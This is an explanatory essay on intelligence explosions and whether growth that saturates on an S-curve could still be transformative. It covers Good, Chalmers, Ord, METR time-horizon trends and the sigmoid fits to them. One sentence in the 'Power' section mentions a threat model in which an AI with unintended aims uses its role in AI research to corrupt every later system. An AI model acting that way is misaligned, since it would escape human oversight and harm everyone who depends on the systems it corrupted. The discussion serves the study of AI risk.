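# Whether an Intelligence Explosion That Levels Off Would Still Be Transformative

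## Intelligence explosions, S-curves and what counts as transformative

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems improving AI systems. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. A common reply, the logistic objection, is that forecasts of explosive AI progress fail because all exponential growth eventually slows and flattens at a ceiling, forming an S-curve. Few people on either side expect endless growth. The two sides disagree about how far above human ability AI would level off, and whether it would transform the world before then.

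### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. The philosopher David Chalmers later laid out the reasoning. As Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reconstructs it, it goes roughly like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
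2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than any human being can.
3. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it lies within the reach of human designers. A better designer can reach further, and can therefore build a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer still, and the step repeats.

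Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Chalmers attaches two conditions. There must be some measure for comparing the intelligence of different systems, and the machines must not be kept from using their abilities by a disaster, a lack of motivation or a deliberate ban.

Good also forecast an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, but his argument does not specify dates, rates of improvement or the size of the gains. Suppose the first machine builds a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, the successor builds one that is 5 points better still, and the gains keep halving. Every machine builds a better one, as step 4 requires, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. Good's steps are therefore compatible with a ceiling, and whether they lead to anything that deserves to be called an explosion depends on quantities he did not estimate.

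The loop in step 4, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one, is usually called recursive self-improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term very broadly. It covers research in which people still do almost all the work, research in which AI does all of it, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, at least in a small way, because AI has found better algorithms for training neural networks and helps to write the code for new AI systems. If the loop makes progress very fast, the result is an intelligence explosion. How fast it must be is a matter of convention. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, decline to set a threshold, and they would count a large one-off jump in the pace of progress even if the pace rose no further.

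### Exponential and logistic growth

Let A stand for the level of whatever is growing, in this case some measure of AI capability. Growth is exponential when A rises at a speed proportional to its own size:

dA/dt = kA

The left-hand side is the speed at which A rises, and the constant k is the growth rate. When A is twice as large, it rises twice as fast, so it doubles at regular intervals of about 0.69/k. The equation has no term that slows this growth.

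The logistic equation adds one factor:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, the level that A approaches and does not pass. While A is tiny compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As A nears K the bracket shrinks towards zero, and growth shrinks with it; this slowing is saturation. The solution is the S-curve:

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here m is the time of the midpoint, when A is half of K and the curve is steepest. The amount A gains each year rises until the midpoint and falls after it.

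If A starts at 1 and initially doubles every year, it reaches the midpoint after about 10 years with a ceiling of 1,000 and after about 20 years with a ceiling of a million. In both cases, the climb from 10 percent to 90 percent of the ceiling takes a little over six years.

People who say that AI progress "will saturate" may be answering any of three questions, and the example shows how far the answers can differ:

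- **How high is the ceiling?** This is K. The equation has no mark for human ability, so the shape of the curve leaves open whether the best humans sit near the top of it or near the bottom.
- **How fast does growth approach the ceiling?** This depends on k. A high ceiling can take centuries to reach or a few years.
- **When does the slowing begin?** This depends on K, on k and on the starting point, and also on what one counts as slowing. Percentage growth falls from the very start: it is down by a tenth when A reaches a tenth of K, and by half at the midpoint. The absolute gain per year keeps rising until the midpoint.

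Growth can also end in ways the logistic equation doesn't describe. Research can stall far below the ceiling because each advance takes more effort than the last. Ord points out that growth can also be faster than exponential and still reach a plateau through the same kind of braking term. K may also be lower than the limit of intelligence itself. Ord lists several such ceilings, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and the most that the available training data can teach.

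Choosing what to put on the vertical axis is harder, because intelligence has no agreed unit and the choice of unit changes the shape of the curve. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players. But an Elo rating is in essence the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially. Ord shows that the choice of unit can also determine whether the curve has a ceiling. If a system makes fewer and fewer mistakes until it makes none, its reliability levels off at 100 percent, while the average time between its mistakes rises to infinity.

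Many models avoid the problem by tracking effective compute, which is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ten times the computing power, with software that is ten times as efficient, gives a hundred times the effective compute, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Effective compute is roughly linked to capability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that, in recent years, a thousandfold increase has produced one jump the size of that from OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to GPT-3, or from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Effective compute is more directly linked to the quantity of AI labour, because more computing power or more efficient software lets more copies of a system run at once.

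Effective compute is still only a proxy for intelligence. Ord concedes that this whole family of models, which describe rising efficiency, captures an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence. He also doubts that, with current methods, even unlimited effective compute would be enough to make a system good at tasks whose output can't be graded automatically. Estimates of the ceiling often use orders of magnitude of effective compute, so they share this limitation.

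### Faster, more numerous or better

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, distinguished three ways AI could surpass people. A speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large number of lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better at thinking.

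Thinking faster, working in greater numbers and thinking better would help a mathematician in different ways. If she worked a hundred times faster, she would do a century of work in a year. A thousand copies of her could try a thousand approaches to a problem at once, though some might have to wait for results from others. Neither change guarantees a proof that needs an idea she could never have had, because she would have to think better to find it.

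Chalmers similarly separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which AI designs faster processors, runs on them, and so designs the next ones sooner. Either could happen without the other, and on his definitions a system that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. He also mentions a "population explosion" of artificial researchers, an effect the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed in 1985.

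In practice the forms can arrive together. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a data center". Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, describe this as millions of systems, each at or beyond the level of the brightest people in virtually all cognitive fields and working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. Speed, number and quality could level off at different points, so a claim that AI will level off near human ability is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

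### Three standards for "transformative"

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on AI's effect on the world, a system could meet it while lacking many human abilities, provided it was good enough at a few very important tasks, such as generating and testing scientific hypotheses.

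In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) collected several later definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition refers to radical changes in "welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz, also in 2018, meant AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's own definition centres on practically irreversible change, which they grade by breadth and severity. They place nuclear weapons at the narrow level because they permanently changed warfare but left most of life unchanged. Electricity is one level higher because it changed nearly everything. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions reach the top level, which they call radical.

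Since people mean such different things by the word, it helps to keep three standards apart.

By the **capability standard**, AI is transformative if its abilities are well beyond those of the best humans in most fields. Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence is close to this. Chalmers uses a finer scale, on which AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ exceeds that person by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. Meeting the capability standard takes more than barely reaching AI+, but much less than reaching AI++.

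To count as transformative for the economy, an intelligence explosion would have to cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Readers tend to underestimate that scale. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than the effects of the Black Death and of both world wars.

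According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold for transformative AI at growth in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) of 3 to 5 times its historical average or more. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a more dramatic yardstick, an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15 percent a year. The scenario is meant as an illustration, not a forecast.

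These are growth rates, though, and the industrial revolution was transformative because growth continued for generations. If productivity rose by 4 percent a year for a decade and then stopped, it would end up about 50 percent higher than it began. That growth might meet the economists' threshold while it lasted, but the total gain would fall far short of Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution. When an explosion levels off, the level productivity reaches matters as much as how fast it grows.

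**Power.** The last standard is a large shift in power between states, between companies, or between humans and AI. It depends on the gap between the parties, so a system could meet it without being far beyond the best humans. Karnofsky allows for this by including surveillance and autonomous weapons among the possible routes to a transition on the scale he has in mind. How an explosion unfolds would also affect who gains power. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States, whereas one that also needed new chip factories and robots would spread power across a wider industrial base. Power could also pass from humans to AI. One danger Ord lists is that a single AI with aims its makers never intended could use its role in AI research to corrupt every later system.

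## The objection that all exponential growth ends in an S-curve

The logistic objection is that growth uses up what it depends on. Bacteria in a dish double at regular intervals until they fill it, and an epidemic grows exponentially until few people are left to infect. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to AI and lists five possible constraints: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of scientific discovery and the unpredictability of the world. The essay also argues that the burden of proof is lopsided, because a single constraint is enough to make a forecast of unending exponential growth wrong.

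Technologies have often levelled off too. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes the objection, gives a good example in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026): the airspeed record. (A sigmoid is an S-curve.) The record climbed through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and eventually ramjets. Each generation improved until it neared its limit, and then a better one took over. Ramjets topped out at about 3,500 km/h. Nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation, so the record still stands.

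The obvious reply is that AI progress has shown no sign of slowing. But an S-curve shows hardly any sign of slowing early on either. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and grow at k = 1 a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 1,000,000. With these values the logistic solution becomes

A(t) = K / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−t))

and the two curves run as follows, next to an exponential with no ceiling at all:

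| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 60 | 148 | 148 |
| 10 | 99.6 | 21,550 | 22,026 |

After two years the curves differ by about 6 percent. After ten, one is more than 200 times the other.

Measurement error easily hides a gap of 6 percent. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that its own readings could be off by roughly a factor of two in either direction, and by more for recent models. With that much error, a single reading could not distinguish the low-ceiling curve from a pure exponential until about 4.6 years in, when the exponential is twice as high. This is also the curve's midpoint, because any logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling is, at its midpoint, about half as high as unchecked growth would have been.

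A long series of readings gives a better forecast than a single reading, but often still a poor one. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues found in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) that S-curves often fit past data very well but still forecast badly, unless the data run from before the curve's midpoint to after it. Data from the growth phase contain very little information about the damping term, which in the logistic equation is the factor (1 − A/K).

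This is a problem for the objection as well as for its targets, because someone who has seen only the early part of a curve can't tell how close the ceiling is. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* puts the ceiling at about our own level of knowledge, "give or take a magnitude". That estimate depends entirely on the paper's views about the five constraints, and the general truth that growth ends doesn't support it.

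### A sigmoid fitted to time horizons

Others have looked in the data for the point where the curve bends. The main recent attempt used METR's time horizons. METR times specialists on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the estimated task length, measured in specialists' time, at which it would succeed half the time. In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

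*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to METR's measurements of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper came out, so on this curve the yearly gains had already begun to shrink.

The fit also implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the midpoint. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, released two months after the fitted midpoint, a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. A curve that passes close to that value must level off below about four and a half hours.

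Ge and colleagues had a reason for expecting a bend. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues suspected that two separate technologies had produced what looked like one exponential: the underlying language models, which were levelling off, and reasoning, which was still new and improving fast. So they built a second model:

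horizon = base capability × (1 + reasoning capability), up to scaling constants

Each component follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted midpoint of 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

They also proved that if several sigmoids with evenly spaced midpoints are multiplied together, the product grows roughly exponentially until the last midpoint and then goes flat, though its growth rate drops as each component levels off. The airspeed record has much the same structure, with engines as the components. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which gives some independent support for treating reasoning separately. In the same analysis, Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on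 tasks whose answers are hard to check.

The single sigmoid fit the data far better than the other models. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 204 for the two-part model with sigmoid components, 340 for METR's exponential, 512 for a flexible spline, and 2,875 for the two-part model with exponential components.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. Ge and colleagues point out that they tested every curve on the same data they had fitted it to, that their models have more free parameters than METR's, and that the curves were fitted by minimising different errors. The last point matters a great deal. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The single sigmoid minimises the squared error of the horizon itself. A 10 percent miss is 12 minutes on a two-hour horizon but six seconds on a one-minute horizon,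 so once squared, the two-hour miss counts 14,400 times as much. The location of the bend therefore depends on a handful of models from 2025 and hardly at all on the six years of earlier data.

METR had also considered logistic curves and decided against using one. Its good reason is that when all the data come from the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. Its other reason, that a logistic fits poorly because growth has not slowed, is not a good one, because a logistic curve with a distant ceiling fits unslowed growth well.

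### What later models did

New measurements contradicted the predicted plateau almost at once. In December 2025, before Ge and colleagues published but too late for their dataset, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. That estimate alone proved little, but eleven days after the date on their paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the newer model's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the ceiling implied by the single sigmoid.

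The old and new readings are not strictly comparable, because METR (2026) had enlarged its task suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Even the larger suite was running out of hard tasks by May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's newer measurements use harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Under the two-part model, growth should have flattened from July, but the doubling time was instead about half the seven months METR first reported.

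That is strong evidence against the dates the two-part model forecast, but Ge and colleagues also claimed that progress will plateau without new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning, which is harder to test. Horizons could have kept rising because developers found such breakthroughs or because reasoning had further to go than the fit allowed, and the time-horizon chart looks the same in both cases. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and offered their own curve as an alternative that deserved equal attention.

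People who extended the exponential also forecast badly, in their case by guessing too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the trend had sped up. By early March she thought 24 hours was much too low.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, forecasts a slowdown more carefully. It estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected a slower pace to return in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly raising the share of computing power they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and that this share can't keep rising for long. A doubling time of 3.6 months is also tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown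 had not arrived by November, but the forecast has another year to run. This is a better kind of forecast than a fitted plateau because it gives a cause that can be checked.

### How far the trend can be trusted

We know fairly well how fast time horizons have been growing. METR treats the human completion time of each task as exact, although some of those times come from a few attempts or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

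A well-established doubling time does not show how the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the measurements: a straight line on a logarithmic scale (an exponential), a quadratic, a power law and a curve that saturates. All four fitted equally well but gave different forecasts. For the date at which AI could complete tasks that would take a person 125 years, the straight line gave a 95 percent interval from June 2031 to October 2033, while the quadratic gave July 2028 to March 2032. Measurements since Moss's analysis in February 2026 are evidence against a curve that saturates soon, but not against one that saturates later.

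Equal distances on the vertical axis may also not represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. The assumption held up well for most of the range but failed between 2 and 30 minutes, because those tasks are all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps.

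Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. When they plotted a direct estimate of each system's ability, suitably rescaled, it was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn that nobody knows how difficulty rises with length for longer tasks. If tasks got harder very quickly beyond 30 hours, horizons would bunch up and the chart would show a plateau, even though the systems were improving as steadily as before. Horizons would shoot up with little real progress if difficulty hardly rose. So when the chart does bend, the cause could be a change in how difficulty rises with task length as easily as a change in AI progress.

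Results on the tasks METR can score automatically may also overstate AI's abilities. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, although the newest models had gone from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

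*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on AI's success at tasks inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the method, since Naam converted the METR figures from a different capability index and did not measure them directly. A shorter horizon also isn't evidence of a ceiling, because a horizon can start low and still double on schedule. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. This slower growth matters more than the gap, because AI speeds up AI research by doing the messy work inside companies, and a doubling time measured on tidy tasks may overstate how fast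 AI is getting better at that work.

### Alexander's default rule

Alexander grants that every exponential eventually levels off, but he objects to people who assume it will do so now. He gives three examples of this mistake. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level out. Year after year, official energy forecasts predicted that solar installations would stop accelerating, but installations kept growing at the same rate. His top example is the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted. These examples show that experts can predict a plateau too early many times in a row, but not how often this happens, because Alexander chose forecasts that had failed, and in his own airspeed example growth did level off.

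He says the best forecast comes from understanding the process. Someone who knows how an infection spreads and how many people can catch it can predict when an epidemic will slow. For a trend nobody understands, he proposes defaulting to Lindy's Law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. Most people date the current era of AI scaling from 2019, which made it seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. Under the rule, it would be expected to last another seven years, with a 22 percent chance of ending within two.

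The reasoning behind the rule is simple enough to check. Suppose we come across a trend at a random moment in its life. We are as likely to be in the first half as in the second, so the median forecast for the time remaining equals the time elapsed. More generally, if the trend is T years old, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (T + x)

With T = 7 and x = 2 this gives 2/9, or 22 percent, which matches Alexander's figure. (The rule has to be about the median. Under this formula the mean time remaining is infinite.)

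Under the same formula, the middle 90 percent of outcomes for a seven-year-old trend runs from about four more months to 133 more years. "Another seven years" is only the median, and quoting it alone as a forecast leaves out most of what the rule implies.

The rule's estimate also depends on the starting date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. If the relevant trend is the faster growth that began with reasoning models in September 2024, it was about 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance of it ending within two years is about 55 percent instead of 22 percent. Both dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

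The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life. It underestimates how much longer a trend will last during the first half of its life and overestimates it during the second. In the last year before the airspeed record stopped climbing, the rule would have predicted decades more growth. Such errors don't refute it, since a median forecast should be too low about half the time and too high about half the time. But people start arguing about the end of a trend when it has become large, expensive and alarming, and by then it may well be closer to its limits than it would be at a random moment.

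Events since May do little to test the rule. METR's November figures show that the trend continued for another six months, which had a probability of about 93 percent under the rule. That result is consistent with nearly any forecast except a plateau by the summer.

Extending the current pace is a harsher test of the rule. Seven more years of doubling every 3.6 months would multiply the time horizon by about ten million, from 27 hours to a task that would take one person roughly 140,000 working years. AI may do work on that scale, but it's hard to see what such a task would be or how METR would time anyone on it. The rule also treats the trend as a black box, which ignores what people already know about AI, such as what data centres cost and how fast algorithms have been improving.

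Alexander wants people who say that AI will never reach some frightening level to either model the process or accept the default. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to anyone who is sure that AI will reach that level, because under the default the trend could also stop within months.

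## Why the argument for self-improvement does not rest on a fitted curve

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion extrapolate from current trends. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil did this to date the "singularity" to around 2045. The word usually means the point at which machine intelligence rapidly outgrows ours. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, calls this school of thought "Accelerating Change". Its boldest claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so the future is fairly predictable.

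Good and Chalmers argue from a cause rather than a fitted curve, and such a forecast can be right before any trend exists. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear reaction could multiply itself if atoms released two neutrons for each one they absorbed. He had no trend to extrapolate, because nobody produced such a chain reaction until 1942.

People who only extend a curve have no answer to the logistic objection, which is that growth eventually levels off. Reasoning from the cause of the growth lets them ask which part of that cause will fail, and how far growth will have gone by then.

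### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's argument of 2010 uses the scale from the first section, on which AI+ is more intelligent than any human and AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. In outline, Chalmers argues:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

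"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has an exception for disasters, bans and the like, which Chalmers calls "defeaters".

Chalmers's case for human-level AI rests partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The step to AI+ depends on an extendible method, his term for one that people can easily improve. Machine learning is probably an extendible method of producing intelligence, because people can improve the learning algorithm. Having children is not, and neither is copying a brain ever more faithfully. The step to AI++ uses Good's reasoning, in which each system builds a better one.

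The argument is compatible with the claim that all growth ends. AI++ is a finite level of intelligence, so growth only has to continue until it reaches that level, and Chalmers says explicitly that a limited number of steps would be enough. Suppose AI++ requires a hundredfold increase in intelligence. That takes 49 generations if each system is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, and seven if each is twice as intelligent. The conclusion would still hold if progress stopped permanently one generation later.

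Anyone who denies the conclusion has to say where the ceiling is. A ceiling at human level would make the step to AI+ impossible. Such a ceiling might exist because nothing can be much more intelligent than we are, or because we are unable to build anything that is. Chalmers finds both ideas possible but not very plausible. A ceiling somewhat above human level would allow AI+ but rule out AI++. Walsh's view is close to this. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years but doubted that runaway growth in its intelligence would follow.

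The objection that growth will run out of resources is stronger than the premises suggest. Chalmers counts resource shortages among the possible defeaters, so a shortage of energy or money could prevent AI++ without making any of his premises false. He admits that most feedback loops in nature slow down or stop for this reason. He answers that foreseeable energy supplies would probably last for many generations of AI+, and that AI+ would find more. That may be right, but it is an estimate about energy and doesn't follow from the argument about machines designing machines.

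Chalmers calls hardware trends a poor guide to when human-level AI will arrive, because he thinks software is the main bottleneck. But one part of his case for AI+ relies on a trend, because he argues that every computing product so far has soon become obsolete and that we should expect the same of human-level AI. The logistic objection applies to that inference.

### Gains that shrink

Progress can level off even if every machine builds a better one, as the halving gains in the first section showed. If the first gain is 1 unit, the total is

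1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

Walsh describes a system that improves itself forever but never more than doubles its intelligence. In Chalmers's example, machines gain 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and so on. If the gains keep halving forever, the machines' intelligence levels off about 21 percent above where it started.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that shrinking gains can also add up without limit. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which eventually passes any number you choose. The mathematics is correct, but the word "eventually" hides a lot:

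| Generations | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … | Gain of 1 every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.998 | 2.93 | 10 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 5.19 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 2.000 | 7.49 | 1,000 |

If gains shrink like the terms of the harmonic series (1, 1/2, 1/3, and so on), their total has no ceiling, but it takes 12,367 generations to reach 10. If each gain is instead 99 percent of the one before, the total has a ceiling, but it is 100 times the first gain. So we need to know how fast gains shrink, not just that they shrink or that their total is finite.

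In *Response to ‘The Singularity’ by David Chalmers*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2012) objected that if each increase in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the last, the series reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because a system counts as the next in the chain only if it is more intelligent than its maker by at least a fixed minimum, δ.

This answers McDermott's formal point, but the definition guarantees only that the next system in the chain, if there is one, will be δ better, not that anyone will be able to build it. Chalmers needs what he calls the proportionality thesis to show that someone could. This thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If gains shrink, the thesis is false. Chalmers accepts that his argument may depend largely on this thesis,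 and he was a little disappointed that none of his commentators had concentrated on it.

His evidence for it is thin. He points out that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, makes two good criticisms. Turing worked when computing was new and the easy discoveries were still available, so his case shows little about returns after many rounds of improvement. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

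Chalmers also reports a parody that shows how much depends on the thesis. A teacher in one of his audiences suggested replacing the machines in the argument with teachers. A superteacher could teach people to be even better teachers, they could do the same for their own pupils, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This argument has the same form as I. J. Good's, yet few people would believe its conclusion. A teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, and human brains can learn only so much. Chalmers notes that a defender of Good can say that designing AI is different in these respects, but that difference doesn't follow from Good's steps alone.

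### Ord's equations

Chalmers does not say how fast the gains would come. Ord examines the speed mathematically in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from a very general equation:

dA/dt = f(A)

A is again the level of AI capability. How fast it rises depends on its current level, because better AI does better research. The function f describes how strong that effect is.

Economists usually make f a power of A:

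dA/dt = kA^p

If p is 0, better AI doesn't speed up research, and A rises in a straight line. If p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. If p is 1, growth is exponential. If p is above 1, each doubling of A more than doubles the speed of progress, and A goes to infinity in a finite time, which is called hyperbolic growth. With p = 2, k = 1 a year and a starting level of 1, A reaches 2 after half a year, 10 after 0.9 years, 100 after 0.99 years and infinity after one year.

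The value of p comes from a model of research, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = kL^λA^(1−β)

Here L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Now suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures the efficiency of its software. The amount of AI labour is then the stock of computing power multiplied by A. If the stock of chips stays fixed, L rises in step with A, and the equation turns into the power law with

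p = 1 + λ − β

Growth is therefore hyperbolic if λ is greater than β, which means that the extra labour does more to speed up research than the growing difficulty does to slow it down. (Researchers often report the ratio λ/β, known as the returns to research or r, which is above 1 in the same cases.)

The main advantage of reasoning from a cause is that it can account for a change that past data don't include. Once AI does the research, better software automatically creates more researchers, which it did not do when people did it. An exponential or sigmoid curve fitted to the period of human research can't reflect that change.

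Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field really expects A to reach infinity. He adds a brake:

dA/dt = f(A) − g(A)

The braking term g starts close to zero and grows until it equals f, at which point progress stops. If f(A) is kA and g(A) is kA²/K, the result is the logistic equation. If f grows faster than linearly with A, the result is an S-curve whose early part is steeper than an exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly concludes that self-improvement could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, but that other conditions typically slow it long before it gets near infinity, which makes the curve S-shaped.

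Such a curve can be unrealistically steep. If we multiply A² in the p = 2 example by the logistic factor (1 − A/K), with a ceiling K of one million, A reaches 1,000 just before the end of the first year and half a million about nine hours later. Nobody could design, train and test one new AI system in that time, let alone the many generations that such a climb would require. The equation allows it because it treats improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain sped up the research immediately.

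### Generation time and the four phases

Ord's main contribution is to put the waiting back in. He calls the time needed to go once around the self-improvement loop the generation time. If A changes only at the end of each loop, the equation becomes

A(next) = A(now) + f(A(now))

With f(A) = A² and one loop a year, A grows from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442 after five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains only a finite number of loops. A could reach infinity only if the generation time shrank towards zero quickly enough to fit infinitely many loops into a finite time.

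Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The waiting times add up to

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

and computing speed becomes infinite after four years. Halving the gains each time produces a ceiling, as in Walsh's example, but halving the waiting times produces an explosion.

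Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines might take decades, and designing better ways to train a model might take months. Some loops take only seconds, such as an AI agent rewriting its surrounding software. But the fast loops improve only a small part of the system, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes.

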